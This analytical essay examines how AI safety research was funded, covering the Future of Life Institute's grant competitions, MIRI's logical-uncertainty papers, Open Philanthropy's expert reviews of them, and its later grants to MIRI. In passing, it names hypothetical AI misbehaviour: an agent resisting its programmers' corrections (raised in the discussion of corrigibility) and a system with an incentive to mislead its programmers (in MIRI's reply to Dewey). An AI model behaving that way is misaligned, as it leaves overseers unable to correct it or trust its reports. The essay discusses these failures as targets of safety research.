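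Fallenstein's project shared its title with that agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which has a section on logical uncertainty. However, the project's abstract does not mention the topic. Fallenstein proposed simplified models of "corrigible" agents, which do not resist their programmers' corrections, and a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The other aims concerned cooperation between agents and how to locate, in an AI's model of the world, the things its goals refer to.

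The biggest result was logical induction. Revathi Kumar's profile for the institute, *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (2016), describes it as progress on agents embedded in their world and as one of MIRI's two or three largest results up to then. Logical induction gave the researchers a way to describe an agent with beliefs about what programs will do, including programs like itself. The profile also lists *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on the other method MIRI had in early 2016, a statistical one. In another listed paper, Andrew Critch proved that programs with realistic limits on computing power can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable.

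The proposal reviewed in 2015 could not have included logical induction, because nobody had thought of it yet. Under *An International Request for Proposals*, the Future of Life Institute's answers to applicants' questions, a renewed project had to remain consistent with "the spirit of the original proposal". MIRI was therefore free to follow its best idea, much as Capecchi had been under his NIH grant.

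But the institute deserves only part of the credit for these papers. Its grant of $250,000 over three years came to about $83,000 a year, which could not have paid everyone who wrote them.

Ramana Kumar wanted to build software to study a problem about self-improving AI. An agent that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe may have to decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs a guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This requires trusting the successor's proof system, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no sufficiently strong, consistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't get this guarantee if its successor uses the same system.

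Researchers had found partial theoretical solutions to this problem. Kumar proposed to implement them in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The project dealt with proof rather than probability, but it is related to logical uncertainty because both concern a reasoner that cannot prove everything it needs to rely on. A logical inductor partly avoids the problem because it learns to trust its own future beliefs without proving them sound.

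Kumar's project produced much less. The institute's September 2016 profile, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016), lists only attendance at two events. Soares explained that month that the work had been slow because the HOL proof assistant itself needed further development. He hoped to check the ideas by coding them and to encourage specialists in software verification to build tools for self-modifying systems. In their slides for a January 2017 conference, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) conceded that it was too early to prove AI systems safe because nobody could yet specify what to prove. They still thought formal methods could help people understand reflective reasoning.

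### What else the money bought

Together, the two theory awards came to $286,750, about 4% of the $7 million. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received $342,727 for a single project, according to *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Revathi Kumar, 2016). His project was on value learning, which is research on getting AI systems to infer what people want from their behaviour. Owain Evans and Paul Christiano also won grants for work on value learning. The largest award, $1.5 million, was more than five times the two theory awards combined and went to a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

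The panel also backed a direct competitor to MIRI's approach. In its application, the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA argued that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into logical paradoxes, "thus not proving much at all". IDSIA proposed to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that worked well in practice.

Stefano Ermon at Stanford won a grant for a more conventional problem related to logical uncertainty. Even when an AI system has a complete probabilistic model of its surroundings, calculating a particular probability exactly can take far too long, although the model determines the answer, as with the distant digit of pi. Faster approximate methods usually come with no guarantee of accuracy. Ermon wanted to provide one by finding limits on the error, rather than develop a general theory of belief.

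This variety was deliberate. Open Philanthropy thought the greatest risk was that the research would not help with AI safety, and it did not think anyone could yet say which approaches would matter. Backing both MIRI and IDSIA offered some protection against that risk.

### The second round, in 2018

The institute ran another competition with $2 million more of Musk's money. Teams submitted 181 applications requesting $47 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), and ten won. Its call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), restricted the subject to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outperform people at all cognitive tasks. The organisers thought other funders were by then paying for research on nearer-term problems.

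The Future of Life Institute's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) now mentions logical uncertainty by name. It draws on MIRI's agenda and includes the question of how solutions to problems like logical uncertainty could work in machine learning systems. It suggests turning them into mathematical criteria that a learning algorithm could optimise. This addresses the main doubt about the theory, which is that it has no connection to the AI people build.

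None of the ten winners in 2018 proposed to work on logical uncertainty, but the awards listed in Conn (2018), *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, include comparable theory. Marcus Hutter, who had also worked on probabilities for mathematical statements, received $276,000 for research on Universal AI, a mathematical theory of an ideal general agent. This was about 14% of the money, and no one in the round received more. In his abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, Hutter admits that the theory lacks an account of agents embedded in the real world and does not reliably model the agent itself. He proposed to fill these gaps, a goal that overlaps with Fallenstein's aims of 2015. The panel was evidently still willing to fund abstract theory, but the awards don't show whether it rejected proposals on logical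 uncertainty or never received a good one.

### Would the research have happened anyway?

In assessing its own contribution, Open Philanthropy looked at about eight of the 37 projects that had been below the cut-off when it decided to give. The panel might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Judging from their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy thought that six of the eight had gone fairly well and that two had made less progress than expected.

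It also thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would. It singled out eight grants to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. It believed these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the competition.

It did not name the eight, but the same doubt applies to Fallenstein's award. MIRI had written its agenda before the call came out and would presumably have kept working on it without the grant. The money may have sped up the work on logical induction or paid for more people to do it, but it is hard to believe that the theorem depended on it. Kumar's case is less clear. A small grant can greatly change what a doctoral student works on, but this one had produced few visible results by early 2017.

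Open Philanthropy was not greatly worried about paying for work that others might have funded. It also wanted to encourage good applicants and to make AI safety a respectable subject among academics. Within a year and a half, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the 37 projects, and 87 workshops that the winners had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought its money had added little to these totals, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

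Some of those papers may report research that their authors would have done anyway under another name. The institute had warned applicants against "fishing for money" by repackaging their existing work, but Open Philanthropy became more worried afterwards that researchers would do this.

### How different was it from an agency?

The institute copied much of a government funding agency's procedure, and its first-round reviewers were mostly professors. If professors tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas when they review for NIH, they could do the same for a private donor. But the institute asked them to apply different criteria. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for NSF, and it gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable. A reviewer of Fallenstein's proposal could therefore doubt MIRI's approach,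 but could hardly object that the subject was too speculative for the competition.

The competition was also easier to enter. Applicants needed no academic credentials, although reviewers could consider qualifications. They did not have to test anything on a working system, which NSF later required. Open Philanthropy had far more influence over the awards than it later had at NSF.

An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of the institute's open letter, and Russell pressed for an NSF call on AI to use wording like that of the 2015 competition. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the competition itself had prompted the contact, but concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over what agencies ask for than it had thought.

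## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy contributed money to the 2015 competition, which another funder ran. In 2016, it had to decide for itself whether to fund MIRI and how much to give. Its staff had talked informally with MIRI for years but still found the research very hard to assess, so they organised a review of individual papers. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews. Soares published replies to the reviews, along with the forecasts he had made before seeing them.

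### Five results and a dozen reviewers

MIRI sent the foundation five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty:

- *Inductive Coherence*;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor;
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy;
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

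The remaining one, Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

The foundation had influenced the choice of papers by asking for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether the next researcher MIRI hired would make a valuable contribution. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have helped to produce.

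Each written paper had two reviewers from among the four advisers, Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. Each paper had two outside reviewers except the one on theorem provers, which had one because the foundation struggled to find anyone with the right background. That makes seven outside reviews, and the foundation does not explain what the eighth outsider did. MIRI asked the foundation to keep logical induction confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews.

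Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the outside reviewers to judge how sound and new the results were, how hard it would be for someone else to get them, and how much they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He asked the advisers to judge whether such results would help with risks from AI.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally, the advisers met for a whole day with Dewey, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, to discuss the research.

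Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. They cover only the three finished papers. The foundation did not publish the reviews of logical induction, MIRI's most important result.

### *Inductive Coherence*

No program can hold fully coherent probabilities for arithmetic, so a program has to revise its probabilities in stages. Earlier researchers required only that these probabilities become coherent in the end. Garrabrant and colleagues thought this requirement too weak, because a program could meet it while giving a theorem an unreasonable probability until it found a proof and then switching to 1.

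They wanted the probabilities to be reasonable before the proof arrives. Write M_n(φ) for the probability of φ at stage n, and consider lists of statements that a program can write out quickly, reaching the nth statement in a time polynomial in n. The main condition concerns three such lists. If one can prove, for every n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then as n grows

M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) → 1.

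The probabilities must come to fit the pattern even if the proofs are far too long to find by stage n. For example, suppose every φ_n is a theorem, and ψ_n and χ_n are both a plain contradiction. Another condition makes the probability of a contradiction approach 0, so the theorems' probabilities must approach 1.

The algorithm that achieves this draws computer programs at random, favouring short ones, and reads each program's output as a list of mathematical claims. It accepts the list if it finds no contradiction with the claims it has already accepted. A statement's probability is its chance of ending up among the accepted claims.

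Both outside reviewers thought the paper competent, but neither was excited by it. They objected first to the algorithm's running time. One of them, who worked on how decision-makers cope with limited computing power, pointed out that it is doubly exponential. At stage n, the algorithm looks for contradictions with proofs up to 2ⁿ symbols long, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 4 billion strings of the maximum length at stage 5. At stage 10, the number has 309 digits.

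Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly that the method was computable, which he considered progress because existing ideals of inductive reasoning, such as Solomonoff's, are not. This is a reasonable defence of a first definition, but the paper was meant to help explain reasoning with too little computing power, and its method needs an enormous amount.

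The reviewers were also unhappy that the guarantees hold only in the limit. Anyone making a decision has to stop at an early stage, and the specialist in limited computation suspected that no program could compute how close the probability at that stage was to its final value. One of the foundation's advisers said this matters for safety because an inductively coherent system can be wrongly certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing. A system that misses a whole class of patterns could still be perfectly safe, the adviser said, if it were suitably unsure of its answers.

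The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system, with a fixed amount of computing, reasons sensibly. The adviser's example of good research was double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how good its situation is. The adviser also thought studying a real system would easily give stronger results. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, estimates its chances of winning from each position. If it can move to a position where it has a winning strategy, it also has one from the current position, so one can check how well its estimates fit that relation.

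Soares described the research as using simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, and did not defend the limiting guarantees as safety guarantees. He agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but thought MIRI would make less difference there because the machine learning community was well placed to do it. That may justify MIRI's choice of subject, but it doesn't address the adviser's point about systems that have to stop and act.

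The other outside reviewer asked for natural examples where the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones do not. Soares agreed that their absence was a weakness and offered an example. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, includes infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so if each had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that a thousand were all true would be about 0.004%, and the chance that all of them were true would be zero. A method that gives the axioms probability zero cannot be used to reason about what follows from them. The new algorithm avoids this because it draws whole programs, and a single short program can list all the axioms.

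This is an advantage, but probably not the kind of example the reviewer had in mind. The most natural example is a distant digit of pi, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit in their conclusion that they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to assign a probability of 1/10 to that digit being a 7.

The hardest question was why anyone should want these properties instead of others. For instance, the specialist in limited computation could not see why the paper has a condition about lists in which each statement implies the next. Soares's published comments do not answer the question directly. The only part of that review they address is its closing remark that MIRI's researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares accepted that the researchers thought differently from most of the field, and said their best results came from "picking low-hanging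 fruit on strange branches".

The paper contains a partial answer. For any given program, at most one of the claims "it stops at exactly step n" can be true, so their probabilities should shrink towards zero as n grows. The proof that they do uses the claims "it stops by step n". Each of these implies the next, so the condition that puzzled the reviewer makes their probabilities converge, which leaves less and less probability for each new step. This gives the condition a use, but doesn't show that a decision-maker with limited time needs it. Soares also didn't answer the reviewer's questions about how to build in prior beliefs and what the final probability of an undecidable statement would mean.

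### *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*

This paper deals with statistical patterns, such as the frequency of 7s in pi. In its setting, a forecaster predicts the results of a stream of computations and learns them only after delays, which can be arbitrarily long. Researchers in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such streams, usually compare a forecaster's average error with that of the best of several other forecasters. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that when delays are unbounded, a forecaster may be unable to do well by this measure.

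Suppose the answers come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A coin toss decides whether each batch is all 1s or all 0s, and the forecaster sees a batch's answers only after it ends. The best forecast is always one half. But if the fourth batch was all 1s, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 answers so far are 1s, and a rival who always predicts 1 has an excellent record. A standard method, which gives more weight to rivals with better records, will now give this one heavy weight. There is then a 50% chance that the method will be badly wrong about the next 10,000 answers.

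The paper's algorithm, EvOp, scores the rivals only on sparse subsets of their forecasts. In this example, it effectively counts each coin toss about once, so always predicting 1 no longer looks like a good strategy. If one of the rivals makes the best possible forecasts given the evidence, EvOp's forecasts converge to the same values.

One outside reviewer, who knew the literature on delayed results well, found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. The reviewer could not confirm that the theorem was true but suspected the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted clarifications of the disputed steps, and the authors added them to the paper.

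The same reviewer asked why the authors had not used the field's existing framework or tried the standard weighting method. Soares admitted that their notation was stranger than necessary, since they "aren't natives to this subfield". He rejected the point about the weighting method because the authors had designed the coin example to show that this method fails. The reviewer seems to have missed this, though the paper may be partly to blame, since the reviewer found its motivation poorly explained.

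The criticism of the paper's assumptions was more serious. The theorem applies only if one of the rival forecasters is already the best possible one. An adviser observed that this amounts to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well. Given that assumption, the adviser thought the result was obvious at a high level and did not address the fundamental obstacles. The outside specialist found it "self-defeating" to allow unlimited computing power when the original question came from a shortage of it.

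Soares defended the assumptions by pointing out how difficult the task was. MIRI wanted a method that could observe every possible program running and learn to predict the predictable ones. The method's only data would be each program's number, stopping time and output. He thought strong assumptions were part of what made any guarantee possible.

The two outside reviewers disagreed about how hard the result was to get. The specialist thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right knowledge could reproduce it in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The other reviewer thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. That reviewer knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays, but the specialist named two papers whose results already covered some cases.

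Soares agreed with nearly everything in the harsher review, including that the algorithm added little to existing knowledge. He thought neither paper was compelling on its own. MIRI had announced them together in April as solutions to two halves of one problem, and said the exciting part was having separated the halves. Anyone who reviewed only one paper would have had difficulty judging the value of that separation. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed the announcement and could imagine that trying to reconcile the two ideas would lead to something more exciting.

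### The theorem-prover paper

A program that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting a successor with the same proof system. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper gets around this obstacle, which was behind Kumar's 2015 grant, by making each level of trust rest on a slightly stronger assumption.

The assumptions concern inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. If a statement can be proved in a model of the logic that assumes n of them, it is true provided that n + 1 exist. This would let a program approve a successor, which could approve another, for as many generations as the initial assumption covers. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that proves these results automatically in HOL, a logic that proof assistants use.

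The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, but thought someone with that background could probably finish in well under a year. The estimate therefore reflects how rare the skills were more than how hard the task was. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built the proof checker such a program would need.

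The two advisers were less enthusiastic about the paper's relevance to safety. One thought it looked like MIRI's most impressive work but felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research, because future AI would probably reason by rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. Even if it did prove theorems, this adviser expected easier solutions, such as allowing only a fixed number of generations or building the program from modules that could be improved separately. Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found it did not help. He thought a fixed number of generations would work in a sense but would leave the underlying confusion about self-reference unresolved.

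The other adviser considered the paper about as promising as other safety research, such as the proposals to the Future of Life Institute. The adviser thought its assumptions were somewhat less plausible than those behind some of that research, but that the case for its relevance was much stronger if they held.

### What Soares had predicted

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how reviewers would respond. Soares gave rough probabilities that an outside reviewer would call each paper bad, middling or good.

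| Paper | Forecast: bad / middling / good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One middling review, one between middling and bad |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two bad reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | "Very mixed", according to Open Philanthropy, which did not publish the reviews |
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% / 65% / 10% | One good review |

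The reviewers did not use these classes, so sorting their reviews into them requires judgement. For example, the specialist who criticised *Inductive Coherence* listed five problems and saw no obvious way to fix them, but also thought the theorems seemed correct and was enthusiastic about the general area.

Soares predicted the reception of *Inductive Coherence* quite accurately. He expected most reviewers to find it well written and correct, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to wonder what it was for. He also predicted the complaint that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications. But he thought that paper was more likely to get a middling review than a bad one, and wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if people called the result incorrect.

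His forecast for the theorem-prover paper looks the least accurate. He put the chance of a good review at only 10% and thought most reviewers would not understand the paper, but its one outside reviewer understood it very well. A single review can't show that the 10% estimate was wrong.

He expected the advisers to be harsher when they considered AI risk, and put the chance of a bad verdict on *Inductive Coherence* at 45%. The only adviser whose review was published rated the paper between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual".

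Soares had also suggested a game theory paper that he thought had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. It was not among the five, perhaps because Christiano had co-authored earlier work on the same problem. The sample therefore probably did not show MIRI's best work by the usual standards of academic reviewers.

### Did the reviewers lack context?

MIRI had warned the foundation that even if MIRI had made substantial progress, reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had given a reason in an email before the reviews. He thought that progress in AI safety at this stage mainly meant clarifying the problems. He expected the techniques that eventually worked to have very simple cores, and a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years to think, "Oh I could have thought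 of that." He saw a proof that looked difficult as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around".

This is a fair objection to judging the papers by how long a graduate student would need to reproduce them, because finding the right question can be harder than answering it. But accepting the objection leaves a funder with very little basis for judging the research, since neither an easy proof nor a hard one would count against it.

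Soares largely predicted the cool reviews, but they don't support MIRI's view, because they would also be likely if the opposite view were true. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by good work 80% of the time, because they lacked context, and by weak work 95% of the time. A cool review should then lower the probability that the work is good from, say, 50% to about 46%. This is weak evidence against MIRI, even if MIRI predicted it. Soares also had a simpler basis for his forecast, since he expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble the ones from IJCAI, a major AI conference.

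The misunderstanding about the weighting method suggests that some context was missing. But the theorem-prover review suggests that an outsider could appreciate MIRI's technical work without long conversations, at least when the work fitted neatly into an existing field.

The opinions of people who did have the context deserve more weight. Dewey had his 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI, yet Open Philanthropy still described itself as "unconvinced of the value of this work". But Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic. The foundation acknowledged that he might understand the problem better. People who find a problem promising may also spend longer thinking about it.

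MIRI was soon proved right about the mathematics, and right to care about the conflict between the two methods. In its 6 September grant announcement, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, but said that the two logical uncertainty papers had led directly to logical induction, a result it released six days later. People who had seen only the earlier papers could not have known what would come of them.

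This does not settle whether the theory matters for safety, which the advisers doubted most. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) suggests one way the theory might become useful. Solomonoff's theory is impractical too, but it led to ensemble methods, which combine many predictors and work well in practice. MIRI hoped logical induction would help researchers develop similar methods for logical uncertainty.

Neither MIRI nor the foundation had set out its full reasoning about the theory's relevance when MIRI announced the grant. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a later summary of the public debate, remarks that it is "not even clear what the disagreement is about". (HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the kind of research in all five results.)

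### Half a million dollars, with reservations

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agent foundations agenda. It also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion, because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively. But there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and deep learning is still the dominant approach ten years later.

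The foundation compared the overall progress in the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. This was a harsh assessment of logical induction and four papers with seven authors between them. It seems slightly inconsistent with one reviewer's estimate that only about 20 people could have started on the theorem-prover paper, but the two are compatible because that reviewer thought universities could train a few such people a year. A single figure for all five results does not show how much they differed, and only one of the four advisers, Christiano, had reviewed logical induction.

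Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. The grant was the largest MIRI had ever received and equalled about a quarter of its annual budget of roughly $2 million. If Open Philanthropy had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have given about $1.5 million a year and probably promised two years of it, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers.

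The foundation thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose a figure that would signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers in the field, although it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs.

Open Philanthropy's first reason for giving MIRI any money was that its own assessment of the research might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the results. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, especially since traditional sources were less likely to fund it than most of the other research Open Philanthropy could support.

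The argument is sound but incomplete. Other funders may have stayed away because they shared the reviewers' doubts, which would make their absence partly a reason for caution. MIRI also had other unconventional supporters. It expected between $1.6 million and $2 million from other sources in 2016, had recently received $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, and held about $2.5 million in reserve. Open Philanthropy's money would therefore help MIRI expand, but the research would probably have continued without it.

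Most of the other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since at least 2001. The foundation believed very few others were paying the problem much attention then, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive some support in recognition of this early work. MIRI had also substantially helped two of the foundation's other grantees get started, and the foundation thought it might do more good in ways that were hard to predict.

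A larger MIRI would bring more technical people into AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from leading AI laboratories. The foundation valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. It also hoped for better results from MIRI's second research agenda, on machine learning, announced in May. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

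Besides its reservations about the theory, the foundation believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it. It also worried that only one member of MIRI's staff, Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy largely accepted the expert reviews and was not persuaded that MIRI's research on logical uncertainty was worth doing. It funded the research anyway because it could consider factors that a panel scoring a research proposal would normally leave out. A science agency that ranked applications by their reviewers' scores would probably have turned MIRI down based on the same reviews.

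Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To continue its support beyond that, it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the theory, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. But it increased its support in 2017, before the two years were up.

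## MIRI's later grants and the end of its theory team

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million in general support, or $1.25 million a year for three years. This was two and a half times the 2016 rate and close to $1.5 million a year, the most the foundation had thought defensible. On balance, the foundation's technical advisers still doubted the value of MIRI's theory. The main change was that one respected researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction and thought very highly of it.

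Open Philanthropy described this reviewer, whom it did not name, as a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded the researcher as outstanding, as did at least one of the foundation's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. No outsider had reviewed logical induction in 2016, when it was still confidential, so the new reviewer was judging a more important result than the papers that had disappointed the earlier reviewers.

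The foundation remained sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how much it differed from other work on AI safety. It also worried less about the signal a large grant would send, because it had by then made several other grants in the field.

### How one enthusiast can decide a grant

Suppose six advisers compare two projects. All six give the first project 6 out of 10. Five of them give the second project 3 and the sixth gives it 9, so its average is 4. A funder that ranks projects by average score will choose the first.

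Now suppose the funder asks about probabilities and payoffs instead. Everyone agrees that the first project will produce 5 units of benefit. The second will produce 100 units if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Five advisers put its chance of working at 2%, and the enthusiast puts it at 30%. If the funder trusts them all equally, its own estimate is

(5 × 2% + 30%) / 6 ≈ 6.7%,

which makes the second project worth about 6.7 units, more than the first. If the sixth adviser had agreed with the others, it would have been worth only 2.

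Both methods take an average, but they give different answers because a score of 9 out of 10 can't represent the belief that success would be worth twenty times as much as the safer project.

A project's difference from other research also matters. If it might help even when the assumptions behind a foundation's other grants are false, it is worth more to the foundation than its chance of success alone would suggest.

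This way of deciding is only as reliable as the figure of 100, which nobody can check. A funder that searches for an enthusiast may also find one for a weak theory. If each expert has a 5% chance of being excited by such a theory, asking 20 experts gives a 64% chance of finding at least one who is. Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a person for some time, so the review deserves slightly less weight. The foundation also said it would not generally make a comparable grant to a laboratory on this basis alone. The review counted for so much because the foundation already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective and history of work on the problem.

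According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and the grant was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily. The condition also meant that other donors had to find MIRI worth supporting.

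### Dewey's objections and MIRI's replies

Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, had published his view of MIRI's theoretical research before MIRI announced the grant. He agreed with much of the case for it, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system if they couldn't describe how it worked in a way that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description.

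Dewey's first objection was that he knew of no case where a complete description of ideal reasoning, derived from axioms, had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedents were Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was hoping for much more. Any practical approximation of MIRI's theory might need too much computing power or lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

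Dewey also expected a very promising theory to have more strong supporters among AI researchers. He thought MIRI's unusual writing style and position outside academia only partly explained the lack of them, since the 2016 reviewers had mostly understood what the papers were trying to do. But he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though it had won over few professional philosophers. This example weakened his argument, because AI researchers could overlook good work in the same way.

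Finally, he saw a more promising alternative, based largely on Paul Christiano's writing. Developers could train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to act cautiously and consult people when unsure. Such a system would not need a perfect model of human judgement, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed, and a system that starts out roughly right could ask for corrections. Dewey thought this approach suited the machine learning of the time and might also cope better with unforeseen problems.

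He gave MIRI's kind of theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems if it reached maturity and they did little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. MIRI's researchers were much more optimistic, and he thought it would be a mistake to assign a very low probability, such as 1%, to their view being closer to the truth than his.

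A 10% chance of significant help with a potential catastrophe can justify a lot of spending. Dewey wanted to support some of this research, partly because academics and other funders were unlikely to. But he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow, because the research would attract fewer AI researchers into safety than other projects would, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep gathering evidence on whether its approach could work. The October grant gave MIRI more support than he had clearly favored, although his estimates did not rule it out.

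Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasons fairly well, but he wanted to change the emphasis. He expected most serious flaws in an advanced AI to stop it from working, or make it misbehave so obviously that nobody would use it, rather than cause a disaster. He was worried about early design choices that look small and are hard to undo. His example was the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws.

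Soares cited Bayesian probability as a precedent because it gives machine learning researchers a principled way to justify their methods. He expected a good account of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using.

Dewey asked which failures the theory was supposed to prevent. MIRI answered that it had many predictable failures in mind, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, but that individual problems in the theory rarely matched individual failures. It expected a better general understanding of how AI systems reason, including under logical uncertainty, to help with many failures at once. This is a coherent reason to do basic research, but it makes the research hard for a funder to assess because there is no particular failure to test it against.

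Developers have since relied heavily on human examples and feedback to train their models, which is much closer to the approach Dewey preferred. He and MIRI disagreed about whether that approach would be enough for systems far more capable than people, and nobody has settled the question.

### A committee that averaged dollars

Open Philanthropy published hardly any new reasoning for its next two general support grants to MIRI. It gave the decision to a small committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers, which set the size of grants to several large organisations connected with effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations. Members could also vote to save some of the money for later. The foundation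 averaged these proposals to set the final amounts.

It chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. Suppose five members would give an organisation $1 million each year and the sixth would give it $7 million. The average is $2 million, whereas a majority would reject anything above $1 million. Averaging dollar amounts therefore lets one enthusiastic member have a large effect, unlike averaging scores out of 10 and funding only the top-ranked proposals.

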